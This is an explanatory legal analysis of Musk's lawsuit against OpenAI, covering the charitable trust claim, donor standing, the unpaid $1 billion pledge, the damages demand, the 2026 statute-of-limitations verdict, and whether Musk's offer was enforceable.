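A charitable trust is created when someone gives property for a stated charitable purpose, which the recipient must then serve. Musk said he gave to OpenAI on the conditions that it remain a nonprofit and that it be open source, sharing its technology publicly. He argued that OpenAI broke both conditions by becoming a closed, for-profit business.

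A trust requires property, so the claim covered only money Musk had paid. OpenAI's lawyers similarly argued that his time, expertise and reputation could not be trust property. The same reasoning excludes the roughly $870 million he would have owed if his offer was a promise to cover the whole shortfall, because OpenAI never received that money and could not have misused it.

OpenAI replied that the donations were ordinary gifts for its general purposes. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and did not object. OpenAI also argued that the conditions he named matched its own public commitments, which would apply to every donor's money. Gonzalez Rogers was not persuaded by this last point. In her ruling of 15 January 2026, which FindLaw reproduces, she reasoned that a donor can give for a specific purpose the charity already has,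 such as medical research at a research hospital. She left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had attached his two conditions, neither of which appears in his November 2015 offer.

### OpenAI's argument that Musk had not donated

OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had never given it any cash. YC.org and his donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity had owned the money before it reached OpenAI, and he could take a tax deduction only because he gave up control of it. By OpenAI's reasoning, if anyone had created a trust, it was Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org.

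Its main precedent was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Philip Pinkert had sued the charity holding his donor-advised fund over fees he considered excessive, and the court found that he lacked standing (the right to bring the case).

Gonzalez Rogers thought OpenAI was reading *Pinkert* too broadly. Pinkert was suing his own fund about fees, and he had never kept any right to advise on fees. Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received his money, and he relied on his right to advise the funds where to send it, which he had kept and used. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

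The judge also had to decide whether a donor can enforce a charitable trust. Musk had applied for permission to sue on the state's behalf and been refused. In California, only the attorney general could once enforce such trusts, but in 1964 the state's supreme court allowed others with a "special interest" in a trust to sue. In a 2005 case, a California appeals court let a donor sue UCLA for failing to properly fill a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had paid for. OpenAI argued that this donor, unlike Musk, had a contractual right to get the gift back if UCLA broke its terms. The judge replied that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school, not back to the donor, so the two cases were more alike than OpenAI claimed.

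The judge's distinction between suing the fund and suing the final recipient seems sound. The tax point is harder to answer. Musk's agreements with the intermediaries described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable", and it is unclear how a donor can give money away unconditionally and still attach conditions that bind the final recipient. The judge dealt with this only briefly. Her decision let the claim go to trial, but it did not establish that a trust existed.

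### How the unpaid money came up

The January ruling describes Musk's donations from 2016 to 2020 without mentioning the $1 billion commitment or his offer to cover the shortfall. OpenAI's lawyers had included the commitment in the background section of their motion, but none of their legal arguments depended on it.

The halt in Musk's quarterly gifts became an issue in his fraud claim, which rested on assurances from Altman and Brockman in September 2017 that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. OpenAI argued that Musk could hardly have relied on these assurances, because he had stopped most of his funding a month earlier. The judge left the question open because Musk had gone on to give millions more. Those later payments, which were for rent, came to only about 1% of the shortfall, but they helped the fraud claim survive until Musk dropped it.

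At trial OpenAI used the pledge to challenge Musk's credibility and motives. Savitt cross-examined Musk about it, and Altman testified that Musk had "abandoned us, not come through on his promises", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* also lists the unfulfilled $1 billion among OpenAI's trial positions, but it is a weak source that gives the wrong year for the state suit. The unfulfilled pledge fit OpenAI's wider argument that Musk had left when he could not get control and was now suing a competitor.

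OpenAI's 2025 counterclaims did not seek the money either. One was for unfair competition and the other for interference with OpenAI's prospective business. According to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*, they accused Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign".

To claim the pledge, OpenAI would have had to argue that two sentences in one of the founders' emails bound Musk to pay hundreds of millions of dollars, while it was denying that the founders had made any binding agreement with him. This may be why it left the claim out, though its lawyers have not said so publicly.

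### The $134 billion claim

Musk's damages claim also started from what he had paid. In January 2026 his lawyers asked for between $79 billion and $134 billion, using calculations by the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan. Wazzan put OpenAI's wrongful gains at $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion, and those of its co-defendant Microsoft at $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion. In the filing, the lawyers credited Musk with about 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding, along with help in recruiting, introductions and credibility. They compared him to an early investor in a startup, who can earn many times the original stake.

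The 60% figure depends heavily on which years count as "early". It is a fair estimate for late 2017, but Musk's share had fallen to about 29% by the end of 2020.

The comparison with an investor is even weaker, because a donor gets no shares. When OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it.

Musk changed his demands in April 2026. He wanted Altman's resignation and a restructuring of the company, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). By the time of the verdict, he was asking for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, AP reported. That remedy fits a charitable trust claim much better than paying Musk a return on his gifts.

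### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The case ended on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Musk had two years to sue for unjust enrichment from when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. He sued in August 2024, so that claim was too late if the two years began before August 2022.

Musk said he had discovered it only in 2023, when OpenAI announced a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. OpenAI pointed to earlier warnings. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment became public that July. In September 2020 he had written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had kept the important details from him, including how much of its staff and intellectual property it had moved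 out of the nonprofit.

Musk had testified before trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". He gave this suspicion as his reason for stopping his quarterly gifts, but the stronger his grounds for it, the harder it was to argue that he could not have known enough to sue until 2023. Suspicion is not the same as knowledge, however, and in January the judge had accepted that his co-founders' reassurances left room for doubt.

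After about two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). They also did not decide what Musk's 2015 offer meant or whether he broke it, and neither side had asked them to.

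Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes a statement in which he said the only open question was when his co-founders had enriched themselves. An academic commentary, the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, predicts that the appeal will depend on a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. If so, the appeal would not address the offer either.

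The verdict did not resolve Musk's antitrust claims or OpenAI's counterclaims, which Gonzalez Rogers had set aside for a second phase. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate everything that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). None of the second-phase claims is for the unpaid money.

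### Whether OpenAI could have enforced the offer

California courts enforce a promise to give to charity only if the donor gets something in return, which lawyers call consideration, or the charity can show that it relied on the promise. Consideration could be the charity's agreement to put the donor's name on a building. In *Grand Lodge v. Farnham* (1886), the California Supreme Court treated a pledge as an offer that the donor can withdraw until the charity spends money or takes on a liability because of it. Under the modern doctrine of promissory estoppel, the promise must be clear, the charity's reliance on it must be reasonable and foreseeable, and the charity must be worse off as a result.

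No court has applied these rules to Musk's email, so any answer is an interpretation. The missing signature is probably the smallest problem, because California law can treat an email as a signed writing. The missing amount does not rule out enforcement, because a court could calculate it by subtracting the other backers' gifts from $1 billion.

The lack of a schedule causes more trouble. If a contract sets no payment date, section 1657 of California's Civil Code makes the payment due as soon as the amount is exactly known. Musk's share could not be known until the other donors had finished giving, and nobody had set a deadline for them. The offer is also odd because Musk wrote to Brockman and Altman in November 2015, before the OpenAI nonprofit came into existence in December.

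Consideration for Musk's promise looks doubtful. He became co-chair, but nothing in the email shows that he offered the money in exchange for the position. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if other funders had pledged because Musk was guaranteeing the total, but the published emails do not show that any of them knew about his offer.

OpenAI's best argument is reliance, because it announced the $1 billion after Musk told it to and hired researchers who had much richer offers elsewhere. But it also has to show that relying on him left it worse off, and it seems never to have spent money expecting him to provide hundreds of millions. OpenAI had expected to spend very little of the total at first. Under the 1886 rule, Musk's email of 20 September 2017 refusing further funding could also count as withdrawing whatever part of the offer OpenAI had not yet acted on.

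A court therefore probably would not have ordered Musk to pay anything close to $870 million. OpenAI would have had a stronger claim to the quarterly gifts, because they had a fixed amount and a regular date, and OpenAI was paying salaries while they came in. If Musk accepted Altman's request for three years of funding, he missed seven payments, worth a total of $35 million. It is unclear whether he accepted more than the annual rate.

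By 2025 OpenAI would also have faced the statute of limitations defense that later defeated Musk. California allows four years to sue on a written contract and two on an unwritten one. Even the four-year period would have ended in August 2021 if counted from the halt in August 2017, or in September 2024 if counted from his last rent payment. OpenAI could have replied that the period starts only when a donor refuses a request for the money, but it would have needed evidence that someone had made such a request.
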